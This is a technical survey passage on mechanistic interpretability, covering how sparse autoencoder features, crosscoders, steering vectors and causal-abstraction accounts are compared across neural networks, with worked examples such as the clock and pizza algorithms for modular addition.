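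The dictionary is trained for agreement in values. Its loss does not depend on the downstream layers, so it weights a direction by how much the activations vary along it. Network B has hidden units x₁ and 10x₂ but outputs only x₁. If we ignore the penalty, a dictionary with one entry would keep the direction of 10x₂ and lose everything that B outputs.

The entries' effects on the output are not used in training, which Bricken and colleagues see as an advantage because those effects can then serve as an independent check. One entry in their 4,096-entry dictionary was active mainly on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the entry was active. Setting this entry to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens.

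### Matching by activity and by effect

*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes interpreting a dictionary entry either by finding the inputs that activate it most or by intervening along its decoder direction. Each method suggests a way to match entries between models. Bricken and colleagues tried both kinds of matching on two copies of their transformer that differed only in random seed, with a separate dictionary for each.

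*Activation similarity* is the correlation between two entries' coefficients over the same tokens, about 41 million in their main comparisons of individual features. They matched each entry in the first dictionary to the entry in the second with the highest correlation. The median correlation among these pairs was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched the transformers' own units the same way. The two Arabic entries had a correlation of 0.91.

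*Logit weight similarity* compares entries by their effects on the logits. Let vᵢₖ be the amount by which one unit of entry i's activation raises the logit of token k. In a one-layer model, we can approximate vᵢₖ by multiplying **u**ᵢ by the weights that follow, because only linear steps and a normalization lie between the layer and the logits. Entries i and j are similar if vᵢₖ and vⱼₖ correlate across all tokens k in the vocabulary.

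The two measures often gave different results. For the Arabic entries, the correlation between logit weights was only 0.23. The most extreme case was a pair of entries active on "pone", an abbreviation of the journal name PLOS ONE in citations. Their activations had a correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights were negatively correlated. Yet both entries clearly predicted the full stop that follows "pone". Only the full stop had a large weight in both models. The other weights in the vocabulary were small and apparently arbitrary, but there were so many of them that they determined the correlation.

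Bricken and colleagues therefore weighted the effects by how much they matter on real text. At each token t, they multiplied the entry's activation by its logit weight for the token that actually came next:

attribution at t = zᵢ(t) · vᵢ,ₙₑₓₜ₍ₜ₎

The correlation between two entries' attributions agreed well with their activation similarity, so the team concluded that activation similarity is a good proxy for both kinds of match in these models.

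Some of this agreement is built in, because the activation is a factor in the attribution. If the next token is always a full stop, the attribution is the activation times a constant. The two "pone" entries would then score about 0.98 whatever they did to the rest of the vocabulary, provided that both made the full stop more likely. The attribution also ignores wrong tokens that an entry promotes, although raising their logits takes probability away from the right one. A more direct test would set each entry to zero and compare the changes in the predictions, but Bricken and colleagues thought this would take too much computation to do for every entry. In a deeper model, later non-linear layers also process the entry's contribution, so no fixed list of logit weights describes its effect.

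Dictionary size also affects matching. The 512-entry dictionary had one entry for base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. The 4,096-entry dictionary had three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues call this *feature splitting*. If two dictionaries split a subject differently, one-to-one matching will leave some entries without a partner, as it did when Li, Yosinski and colleagues compared single units.

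### Two dictionaries for the same network

When two entries fail to match, the networks may differ, or the autoencoders may have divided the same activations differently. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, isolated the second cause by training two autoencoders on the same layer of one language model, Pythia 160M, with the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the autoencoders' random starting weights differed.

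Each dictionary had 32,768 entries. The researchers matched entries using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average similarity. They ran it separately on the encoder and decoder vectors, measuring similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way. They counted an entry as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time.

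Comparing weights in this way makes sense only because both dictionaries describe the same layer. The encoder vectors then largely determine when two entries are active, and both decoder vectors feed into the same downstream layers. The criterion therefore roughly covers both when entries are active and what effect they have.

Only 42% of the entries were shared. The figure was 30% for a dictionary of about 131,000 entries on a layer of Llama 3 8B, a larger model. The cutoff matters less here than in the 2015 study of single units, because the cosines formed two groups, one high and one low. Matching each entry to its nearest neighbour, instead of matching entries one-to-one, made almost no difference.

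Paulo and Belrose trained seven more autoencoders with different seeds and compared all 36 pairs among the nine. About 35% of the entries in a dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly with each added seed, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the data much better than one that does not.

Some of the unmatched entries were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written description of it predicted its activity with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary responded to short fragments inside longer words, and the pair's average cosine was 0.10. On average, though, entries that recurred in more dictionaries were easier to describe.

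Overlap depended heavily on the method of training. It was greater for smaller dictionaries and longer training, and for autoencoders trained with the L1 penalty than for newer TopK autoencoders, which keep the k largest coefficients and set the rest to zero. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features a model truly uses.

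That seems right for single entries, but two dictionaries that share no entries can still describe the same space. Suppose a layer's activations fill a plane. One dictionary covers it with three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another uses 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either can reconstruct any point exactly with at most two active entries. But the nearest directions are 60 degrees apart, so the highest cosine is 0.5 and no entries would match under Paulo and Belrose's criterion. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), a paper on seed dependence, draws this distinction in its title.

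### Matching across different models

Cosine similarity can't compare directions from two different models, because the models share no coordinates and often differ in their number of dimensions. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) instead matched sparse autoencoder features by the similarity of their activations, which required models that divide text into the same tokens. Its comparisons included Pythia 70M with Pythia 160M, and the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2.

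They paired each entry with its best-correlated partner, then dropped pairs that were most active on punctuation, spaces or end-of-text markers, pairs that shared no word among their five most activating tokens, and pairs in which several entries had the same partner. About 20% of the pairs typically remained.

For the remaining pairs, they tested whether the entries are arranged the same way in both models. They put each model's decoder vectors in a table, with paired entries in matching rows, and compared the two tables with SVCCA and representational similarity analysis. Each row now stands for a feature instead of an input, so a high score means that features with similar directions in one model tend to have similar directions in the other. Between layer 11 of the smaller Gemma 2 and layer 21 of the larger one, SVCCA gave 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings, and representational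 similarity analysis gave 0.195, compared with 0.0004.

Groups of entries about the same subject were often similar too. Between a layer of Pythia 70M and one of Pythia 160M, 24 paired entries for emotions scored 0.83 on SVCCA, against a random baseline of 0.15. But 21 entries for countries in two generations of Gemma scored 0.39, which was not significantly above chance.

These results show that the pairing carries information about geometry, but they are weaker evidence of how many features two models share, because the scores describe only the pairs that survived the filters. The matching also used few tokens, between 10,000 and 30,000 in the main comparisons. An entry as rare as the one for "pone", which is active on 0.02% of tokens, would be active about five times in a sample of 22,500, and a few coincidences could give it a high correlation with the wrong partner. But Lan and colleagues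 found similar results for the Pythia models with 90,000 tokens, and requiring a shared word should remove some accidental pairs.

Lan and colleagues' controls show that similarity scores depend on the autoencoders as well as the models. When they compared a trained Pythia 70M with a copy whose weights were random, only about 1% of the feature pairs remained and their similarity was very low, so the method does not simply detect patterns in the text. But when they trained two autoencoders with different seeds on the same Pythia 70M, SVCCA for the same layer averaged only 0.376, compared with 0.70 between two different Gemma models. They attribute the low score to training these autoencoders on only 100 million tokens, while the public Pythia autoencoders were trained on about 8 billion. A cross-model score should therefore be compared with the score between two equally well-trained autoencoders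 for one model.

A shared random seed can also inflate similarity. Paulo and Belrose learned from the team behind Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Gemma 2, that all of its autoencoders started from the same seed. They suspect that this helped another group match features between adjacent layers. Lan and colleagues also used autoencoders from Gemma Scope. The shared seed is unlikely to explain the similarity they found between models whose layers differ in width, but it could have increased the similarity they found between the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and its instruction-trained version.

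### Training a dictionary on the output

If reconstruction gives too much weight to directions the model doesn't use, one remedy is to change the target. Dan Braun (not the Braun who studied linear networks), Taylor and colleagues (2024) did this for GPT-2 small, an early 12-layer language model, in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. They compared three kinds of dictionary, all with an L1 penalty.

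The researchers train the *local* dictionary to reconstruct the activations. To train the *end-to-end* dictionary, they replace the layer's activations with the autoencoder's output, run the remaining layers, and penalize the KL divergence between the new predictions and the original ones, which is zero if the predicted probabilities are identical. The model's weights stay fixed. The third kind, *end-to-end with downstream reconstruction*, adds a penalty for changing the activations of later layers. The table compares one dictionary of each kind for activations in the middle of the network. The rise in loss is how much the model's prediction error increases from 3.139 when the dictionary's output replaces the activations.

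| Training target | Active entries per token | Entries in use | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations (local) | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output (end-to-end) | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The local dictionary needs about two and a half times as many active entries as the end-to-end one to preserve the predictions equally well. Some of what it keeps must therefore have little effect on the output.

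Dan Braun and colleagues identified one such direction before layer 10. The activations vary most along this direction, mainly because of extreme values at the first token of each text. The local dictionary reproduced it faithfully. The third kind of dictionary did so only at the first token, where the correlation between original and reconstruction was 0.996, compared with 0.262 at later tokens. When the researchers replaced the values at later tokens with values from other texts, the predictions changed by a KL divergence of only 0.01, the smallest change among the 30 directions with the most variance. At those tokens, the direction, like the unit 10x₂ in network B, has a large effect on the reconstruction error and almost none on the output.

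The local dictionary had 593 entries in a cluster pointing partly away from this direction, while the other had two in the same region. So two models' local dictionaries could contain many entries that match by activity but at least partly reflect variation that neither model needs.

An end-to-end dictionary can also fail in the opposite way, by preserving the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. The training objective can even encourage this, as it does in the two-unit network for |x₁ − x₂|. The network's hidden units h₁ and h₂ are never active together, and its output is their sum. An accurate dictionary has one entry for each unit, and the coefficients add up to |x₁ − x₂|. But a single entry in the direction (1, 1)/√2, with coefficient (h₁ + h₂)/√2, gives the same output with a total coefficient 29% lower. This single entry therefore has a lower L1 penalty, even though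 its reconstruction makes both units active at once and no longer shows which input was larger.

Something similar seems to happen in GPT-2. The end-to-end dictionary raised the loss about as much as the local one, but it moved the activations of later layers much further from their normal values. Its reconstructed activations were on average only 31% of their normal length, excluding the first token. The model tolerates this partly because it normalizes activations before using them. End-to-end dictionaries trained with different seeds also had quite different entries, which suggests that many sets of features can produce nearly the same predictions.

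The penalty on later activations reduced errors in later layers almost to those of the local dictionary and made the entries similar across seeds. Local dictionaries were also similar across seeds in this study, unlike in Paulo and Belrose's. Paulo and Belrose attribute such differences to dictionary size and to their use of TopK instead of an L1 penalty.

For matching, the third kind of dictionary looks like the best compromise, although it takes two to three and a half times as long to train as a local one. Its entries may not all be useful, since later layers also contain variation that the output ignores. The end-to-end result shows that similar predictions do not imply similar entries. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the same point in its subtitle, "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility".

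### One dictionary for two models

Crosscoders, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoid matching two dictionaries by training a single one on both models. A common use is to compare a base model, trained only to predict text, with a chat model made from it by further training. The encoder reads the activations of both models and computes one coefficient zⱼ for each entry. The decoder has two directions per entry, **u**ⱼ for the base model and **w**ⱼ for the chat model:

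**a**_base ≈ z₁**u**₁ + z₂**u**₂ + …

**a**_chat ≈ z₁**w**₁ + z₂**w**₂ + …

(plus a constant in each case). If an entry is useful for only one model, its direction for the other should shrink to zero. Lindsey and colleagues therefore classified entries by the lengths of the two directions. The score

½ · [1 + (‖**w**ⱼ‖ − ‖**u**ⱼ‖) / max(‖**w**ⱼ‖, ‖**u**ⱼ‖)]

is 1 if only the chat model has the entry, 0 if only the base model has it, and ½ if the lengths are equal.

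Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, show that a score of 1 can be an artefact of the L1 penalty, which for a crosscoder is

λ · Σⱼ zⱼ(‖**u**ⱼ‖ + ‖**w**ⱼ‖)

The first problem is *complete shrinkage*. Suppose a feature has strength s in the base model whenever it is active, and we fix its coefficient at 1. Training sets the length b of the base direction to minimize (s − b)² + λb. The minimum is at b = s − λ/2, or at zero if s is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a feature of strength 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model gets direction lengths of 0.8 and 0. The crosscoder therefore classifies it as exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has it too.

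The second problem is *latent decoupling*. A shared feature with a direction of length 1 in each model adds a penalty of 2λz when the crosscoder represents it as one entry. The crosscoder can also represent it as two entries, one for each model, that are active on the same inputs. Each adds a penalty of λz, so the total is the same, and training doesn't prevent the crosscoder from splitting a shared feature into two that each seem exclusive to one model. Minder and colleagues found pairs of this kind whose directions had a cosine of 1.

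To detect shrinkage and decoupling, they take an entry that seems exclusive to the chat model and find the multiple β of its contribution zⱼ**w**ⱼ that best explains the base model's activations. They divide this β by the corresponding value for the chat model. A ratio near zero means the entry is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near one means both models have it equally. They then repeat the calculation separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction of the activations and on the error it leaves. If shrinkage occurred, the feature should appear in the base model's error. If decoupling occurred, it should appear in the base model's reconstruction, because other entries supply it.

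They applied this to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 entries that seemed exclusive to the chat model, but many had ratios as high as those of shared entries. They then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which has no penalty on length and keeps a fixed number of the strongest entries across each batch of texts. Training therefore no longer pushes weak directions to zero, and a split feature takes up two places instead of one. The exclusive entries of this crosscoder showed almost no sign of either problem. They included entries for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal. The length score now also picked out entries that helped to explain the difference between the two models' predictions.

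A match should show, among other things, that a feature is active on the same inputs in both models. Even a correctly trained crosscoder assumes this, because it uses the same coefficient for both models. The length score indicates whether each model has a direction that goes with this activity, but it doesn't compare what the two models do with the feature. Their use of it could differ if further training changed the downstream layers.

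### Moving a steering vector to another model

A steering vector is a list of numbers that we add to a model's activations while it runs, to make some behaviour more likely. If two models share a feature, a vector that steers one should also steer the other once translated into the other's activation space, so we can test a match by its effect on behaviour.

Suppose an affine map turns the first model's activations **a** into M**a** + **c** in the second. Adding **v** in the first model corresponds to adding M**v** in the second, because the constant cancels:

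M(**a** + **v**) + **c** − (M**a** + **c**) = M**v**

*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports successful transfers of steering vectors from the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 to the 8-billion version, even though their activations have different numbers of dimensions. The transfer requires the models' unembedding vectors to be arranged similarly. Each token has one such vector, and its logit is the dot product of that vector with the final activations. A similar arrangement plausibly helps because a steering vector makes some tokens more likely than others, and the unembedding vectors describe directions in terms of those tokens.

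Transfer can also fail where both models have a usable direction. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved vectors for controlling language between the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. In the Bulgarian–English test, the smaller model's own steering vector was 31% accurate, but the vector from the larger model was only 1% accurate. For Czech and English, the accuracies were 42% and 2%. These are two of the weaker cases, and transfer worked better for languages that are more common in web text. The smaller model responded to its own vectors, so it had a direction for the behaviour that the transferred vector missed. This is probably because the map between the models was trained on too little text in these languages, but the two models may also represent rare languages differently.

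A successful transfer also needs controls. Stitching maps can produce the right answers from activations that the receiving model would never produce on its own, and a translated vector might do the same. A good control would be to translate vectors of the same length for unrelated behaviours. If they steer the second model towards the original behaviour just as well, the match is not specific.

Probes, which read a feature instead of changing it, translate between models by a different rule than steering vectors do. If the second model's activations are M**a** and M is invertible, a steering vector **v** becomes M**v**, but a linear probe with weights **p** becomes (M⁻¹)ᵀ**p**. For example, if the second model is a copy of the first in which one unit's activation is twice as large, the steering vector (1, 0) becomes (2, 0), but the probe (1, 0) becomes (½, 0). If a translated probe still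 reads the feature correctly, the second model holds the information in the corresponding place. If a translated steering vector works, the second model responds to changes there. Either can succeed without the other. In network B, a translated probe could read 10x₂ perfectly, but adding to that unit would never change the output.

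## Do equal outputs and equal features mean an equal mechanism?

Two networks can have the same activations and outputs on every input and still respond differently when we change an activation directly. Suppose each network has two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, that take the same value h on any given input. One network outputs 3h₁ − h₂ and the other outputs h₁ + h₂, so both give 2h. If we set h₁ to zero and leave h₂ alone, the first gives −h and the second gives h. The hidden units agree in value but aren't functionally equivalent in the strictest of the four senses, which requires them to have the same causal role.

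Researchers usually compare causal roles using an algorithm simple enough to write down. Two networks have the same mechanism, at that level of detail, if the algorithm describes both and predicts what happens when we change the corresponding parts of each.

### Testing an algorithm by swapping values

The theory of causal abstraction makes this idea precise, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes it as a common language for interpretability. An algorithm abstracts a network if some map turns the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables so that matching interventions on the network and the algorithm have matching effects. The standard test is the interchange intervention. We run the network and the algorithm on one input, replace an intermediate value in each with its value from another input, and compare the results.

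Two algorithms add three numbers. The first computes s = a + b and then s + c, while the second computes t = b + c and then a + t. They always give the same total, but their outputs can differ if we replace the intermediate value, s or t, with its value from another input. For example, suppose the input is (1, 2, 3) and the replacement comes from (4, 0, 7). In the first algorithm, s becomes 4 + 0 = 4 and the output is 4 + 3 = 7. In the second, t becomes 0 + 7 = 7 and the output is 1 + 7 = 8.

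Suppose a network has hidden units h₁ = a + b and h₂ = c and outputs their sum. If we copy h₁ from the source run, the output is 7, as the first algorithm predicts. The second algorithm doesn't fit this layer, because b + c can't be computed from a + b and c. If we repeat the test on many pairs of inputs, the network's interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which it gives the predicted answer.

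A network may spread one variable over many units. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) describe a common solution, distributed alignment search, in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. A reversible alignment map turns a layer's activations into new coordinates. We swap some of these coordinates, then use the inverse map to turn the result back into activations. The map is usually a rotation or reflection, and we train it so that the network's output after a swap matches the algorithm's as often as possible.

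### Clocks and pizzas

The best-known dispute about whether networks share a mechanism concerns modular addition, which keeps only the remainder of a sum. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add modulo 59 and concluded that they learned two different algorithms. Both begin by placing each number on a circle:

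E_a = (cos wa, sin wa),  w = 2πk/59

where k is a whole number, the frequency of the circle. The *clock* algorithm then adds the two angles, using identities such as

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

This requires the network to multiply. The *pizza* algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points:

(E_a + E_b)/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The midpoint lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre at half the angle of the answer. Later steps double the angle using only absolute values, which ReLU units can compute easily. The table shows both algorithms for 10 + 3 on a 12-hour clock.

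| Step | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Place the numbers | 300° and 90° | 300° and 90° |
| Combine them | Sum of angles: 390°, or 30° | Midpoint: at 15°, 0.26 from the centre |
| Find the answer | 30° is 1 o'clock | Twice 15° is 30°, or 1 o'clock |
| Score of the right answer | 1 | 0.26 |

The clock scores a candidate answer c as cos w(a + b − c), and the pizza multiplies this score by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. For opposite numbers such as 10 and 4, the midpoint is the centre of the circle, so there is no angle to double. No two numbers are exactly opposite modulo 59, but nearly opposite pairs still produce weak scores. The network compensates by using several circles with different frequencies. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right, compared with 91.4% for three circles.

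In a transformer, attention combines information from different tokens. The pizza network had constant attention, which always gives the tokens the same weights, while the clock network had ordinary trained attention. In the pizza algorithm, only the sum of the two embeddings matters, so the same small change to either one should have the same effect on the scores. Zhong and colleagues tested this by measuring the cosine between the two gradients, which averaged 0.99 in the pizza network and 0.33 in the clock network. When they isolated single circles in the pizza network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores and the clock formula about 75%. However, *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes that they confirmed the angle-doubling step only by running the layer on every possible input, which shows what the layer computes but not how.

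Zhong and colleagues compare networks by the operations they perform and how they respond to small changes, which comes close to comparing causal roles. Two later papers compare something else and find more unity.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) accept that the low-level steps can differ but argue that all these networks follow one abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Addition modulo 59 can't be split into smaller problems this way because 59 is prime. Instead, each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of neighbours on its circle.

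The main circles in Zhong and colleagues' pizza network had frequencies 17, 3 and 44, and neighbouring numbers on them differ by 7, 20 and 4 respectively. If the answer is 10 and each circle narrows it down only to 10 and its two neighbours, the first circle leaves 3, 10 and 17, the second 49, 10 and 30, and the third 6, 10 and 14. Only 10 is in all three groups. A real network works on the same principle, but with wider groups and graded scores. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed for a reasonable margin grows only logarithmically with the modulus, and their counts from trained networks fit this well.

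They compare clock and pizza circuits to programs that run the same search with different data structures. This is a legitimate sense of sameness, but it is easier to satisfy the more abstractly the algorithm is described. At the extreme, "output the remainder" describes every network that solves the task.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make a stronger claim, that networks with constant and trained attention use the same representation and that the clock doesn't occur naturally. They group the units that share a frequency and look at the totals these units receive before the ReLU. Each total is approximately

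cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′)

where φ and φ′ are the unit's phases for the two inputs. If the phases are equal, this becomes

(cos wa + cos wb) · cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) · sin φ

so every unit in the group computes a weighted sum of the same two coordinates, those of E_a + E_b. This is the pizza's midpoint, apart from a factor of two. A clock would instead give totals that depend only on a + b.

In the published clock network from the 2023 study, two principal components explained more than 99% of a group's variance and formed the pizza's disc. Training hundreds of new networks confirmed that the phases are usually close to equal with either kind of attention. A fourth design, which receives the two embeddings side by side, had independent phases and needed four components, which formed a torus (the surface of a ring). Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues include this design in the same family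 because a linear projection turns the torus into the disc. But projections can discard information, so this standard is looser than the invertible maps that most definitions of agreement require.

Their comparison covers the values for all 3,481 possible pairs of inputs. It is good evidence that the clock does not describe what the first layer of units receives. But the gradient test measures what happens when an embedding moves slightly away from its place on the circle. Trained attention weights depend on the embeddings, so a network could put every real pair of inputs on the disc and still respond unequally to changes in the two numbers. The networks may therefore agree in values at this layer but differ in how they produce them.

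### Several accounts of one network

Showing that two networks match the same algorithm is weak evidence that they share a mechanism if each also matches other algorithms. Suppose a network keeps a, b and c in three separate hidden units and adds them only at the output, so the hidden layer computes neither a + b nor b + c. We can still rotate the hidden layer so that one coordinate is (a + b)/√2, and swapping this coordinate has exactly the effect that an algorithm with the intermediate step s = a + b predicts. A different rotation gives the coordinate (b + c)/√2, which matches an algorithm with the step t = b + c just as exactly.

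Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted such rival accounts in networks small enough to search thoroughly. In one network, which had two hidden layers of three units and computed exclusive or, they found 85 circuits, parts of the network that give the right answers by themselves. Each circuit allowed an average of about 536 consistent ways to interpret its units as logic gates such as "and" and "or", for a total of 45,543 accounts. They then started from two candidate algorithms and searched for units that matched the algorithms' variables under interchange interventions. Both algorithms had mappings with perfect scores, 159 in total.

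Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit-based accounts from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of accounts, at least up to four gates. A network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

Some of these accounts may reflect real redundancy. For example, |x₁ − x₂| and max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 2·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) both compute exclusive or, and each needs two hidden units. A network with all four units could output the average of the two formulas. If we delete either pair, the output for unequal inputs falls from 1 to ½, which is still correct if we count anything above ¼ as one. The first pair checks for "the first input without the second, or the reverse", and the second checks for "at least one input but not both".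 Each description is right about its own half of the network. But redundancy can't explain why hundreds of accounts fit a single circuit. Exclusive or also has only four possible inputs, so a wrong account has few chances to fail.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. One is that we may not need a unique account if the one we have predicts the network's behaviour and lets us control it. That may be enough for an engineer, but someone comparing two networks has to know which of their many accounts to compare. Choosing the simplest account isn't enough, since simplicity failed to single one out in these experiments. A more promising reply is to require an account to cover all the network's states and to justify leaving any component out. In the network with four hidden units, this would rule out both partial descriptions and keep the combined one. Méloux and colleagues also suggest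 testing each account against several criteria.

### Alignment maps without limits

The choice of alignment map causes a second difficulty. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task abstracts every network that solves it, as tested by interchange interventions. The theorem also requires that the possible inputs be countable, as texts and digital images are. No two inputs may have the same activations in any layer, and every layer must be able to produce every output. The network must also have enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

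These conditions matter because they let a complicated map work like a lookup table. If every input produces distinct activations, the map can use them to identify the input, retrieve the algorithm's variables for it, and produce activations that the downstream layers will turn into the required answer. To do this, the map must encode complete information about the network, so it may contain most of the algorithm itself.

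The experiments go beyond the theorem, because they include networks that can't solve the task. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification. Given "When Ann and Tom met, Tom gave a book to", the model should continue with "Ann". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. With a sufficiently complex map, even models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. Simpler maps worked only after the language model had been trained for longer, and accuracy with linear maps followed the model's own performance more closely.

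We could allow only linear maps. This rules out lookup tables, and each layer can use a linear coordinate directly because it begins by taking weighted sums of activations. But some networks may encode variables non-linearly, and a linear map would miss those variables. Sutter and colleagues also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even linear maps can partly learn the task. We have to decide which maps to allow before we can interpret the result, as with the readers in the theory of usable information.

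Another reply is to test the map on new material. In one experiment, Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, and the complex map no longer worked well. This suggests that it had learned facts about particular names instead of how the model represents their order. Testing this way helps, but it doesn't solve the whole problem, because other complex maps did generalize to new inputs.

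### Swaps that create abnormal activations

An interchange intervention can also give the right answer through a path that the network never normally uses. Méloux and colleagues recount a debate on this point. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that interventions may activate *dormant pathways*, which can affect the output but do nothing on ordinary inputs. A small linear network shows how this can deceive us. It has three hidden units and outputs x:

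h₁ = x,  h₂ = 0,  h₃ = x,  output = 2h₂ + h₃

The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero, so only h₃ contributes. Suppose we nevertheless swap the coordinate (h₁ + h₂)/√2. If x is −1 and the source has x = 1, the first two units change from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The output becomes 2 − 1 = 1, as we would expect if this coordinate stored x. The same calculation works for any pair of inputs, so the interchange intervention accuracy is perfect.

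The swap succeeds because it gives h₂ a value that no input produces, as stitching maps can also do. Swapping both units completely exposes the error: they change from (−1, 0) to (1, 0), but the output stays at −1. If the coordinate carried x, swapping the whole plane that contains it should also change the output. Checking whether the changed activations resemble ordinary ones would also reveal the problem.

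In their 2024 reply to Makelov and colleagues, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued that an account found by distributed alignment search can still be used to predict and manipulate the network's behaviour. The example supports this, since changing the coordinate reliably controls the output. But the network may not use the coordinate when we don't intervene, so two networks that both pass such a test may process ordinary inputs differently.

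### Comparing mechanisms without describing them

If a network can have many valid explanations, comparing two networks using only one explanation of each is unreliable. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, therefore compare whole families of networks. They define an interpretation as an algorithm at a chosen level of detail. A network implements an interpretation if the interpretation describes it under an allowed alignment map, and two interpretations are equivalent if exactly the same networks implement both.

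Two interpretations are approximately equivalent if the Hausdorff distance between their sets of implementations is below a tolerance ε. The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance, in either direction, from an implementation of one interpretation to the nearest implementation of the other. The distance between two implementations depends on the values of their internal variables on the same inputs, so this definition of an equal mechanism rests on agreement in values.

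Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence with a procedure called Congruity. They identify the circuit that each of two models uses for the task, then make variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave the mechanism intact. They then check whether a variant's representations are closer to those of another variant of the same model than to those of the other model. The score is 1 if this happens half the time, which means the two families are indistinguishable, and 0 if it always happens. The procedure requires knowing the models' circuits but not the algorithm they carry out.

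This can correct for differences in value that don't matter. Network B outputs x₁ but also has an unused unit, 10x₂, that network A lacks, and the CKA between the two networks was only 0.01. Deleting the unit from B gives a variant that is as far from B as A is, so the low CKA is no longer evidence that A and B use different mechanisms.

Sun and Toneva also derive bounds that connect the distance between interpretations, d_interp, to the distance between representations, d_repr:

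[d_repr − (δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ)] / (L + 1) ≤ d_interp ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + 2ω + d_repr + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ

Here d_repr is the error that remains when linear maps predict each network's representations from the other's, and Δ is an upper bound on the difference between the two networks' outputs. κ₁ and κ₂ are the largest distances between two implementations of the same interpretation. If an interpretation is so vague that very different networks implement it, these distances are large, and we can infer little about it from similar representations. L bounds how much a small change in a circuit can alter the representation, and ω is the error in recovering the relevant parts of the circuit from the representation.

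The most demanding assumption concerns δ₁ and δ₂. A linear map must be able to predict the network's output from each recorded layer, and another must be able to predict the layer from the output, both to within δ. Network B fails this requirement because no map can recover 10x₂ from an output of x₁. If the assumption does hold with small errors, we can predict a layer of the first network from a layer of the second by using linear maps to go through their outputs. The maps are not allowed to enlarge errors, so the total error is at most δ₁ + Δ + δ₂, which is exactly the amount the lower bound subtracts from d_repr. The bound is therefore never above zero for a single layer and one direction of prediction, and it can be informative only when errors add up across layers or directions. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that linear similarity may also describe curved representations poorly.

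The experiments support the method better than the bounds do. In the first, Sun and Toneva wrote six transformers by hand to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four sorted the list and two used counting. Sun and Toneva made 100 variants of each transformer, all at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between variants of the same program, averaged 0.43 within the sorting group, and fell to 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. Congruity therefore separated programs with nearly the same outputs and reflected how closely their methods were related.

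The second experiment used indirect object identification. Merullo and colleagues (2024) had found that the small and medium versions of GPT-2 use the same circuit for this task, and Tigges and colleagues (2024) had found that Pythia models of different sizes share a different one. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If such results hold up, researchers could study a mechanism in a small model and apply the findings to a large one.

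A third experiment compared GPT-2's next-token prediction with its circuit for naming parts of speech. The score was 0.48 over all tokens, and higher for closing brackets and the punctuation that ends a sentence. Sun and Toneva had expected the higher scores because these tokens depend heavily on syntax. Unlike with the hand-written programs, however, nobody knows the correct answer here.

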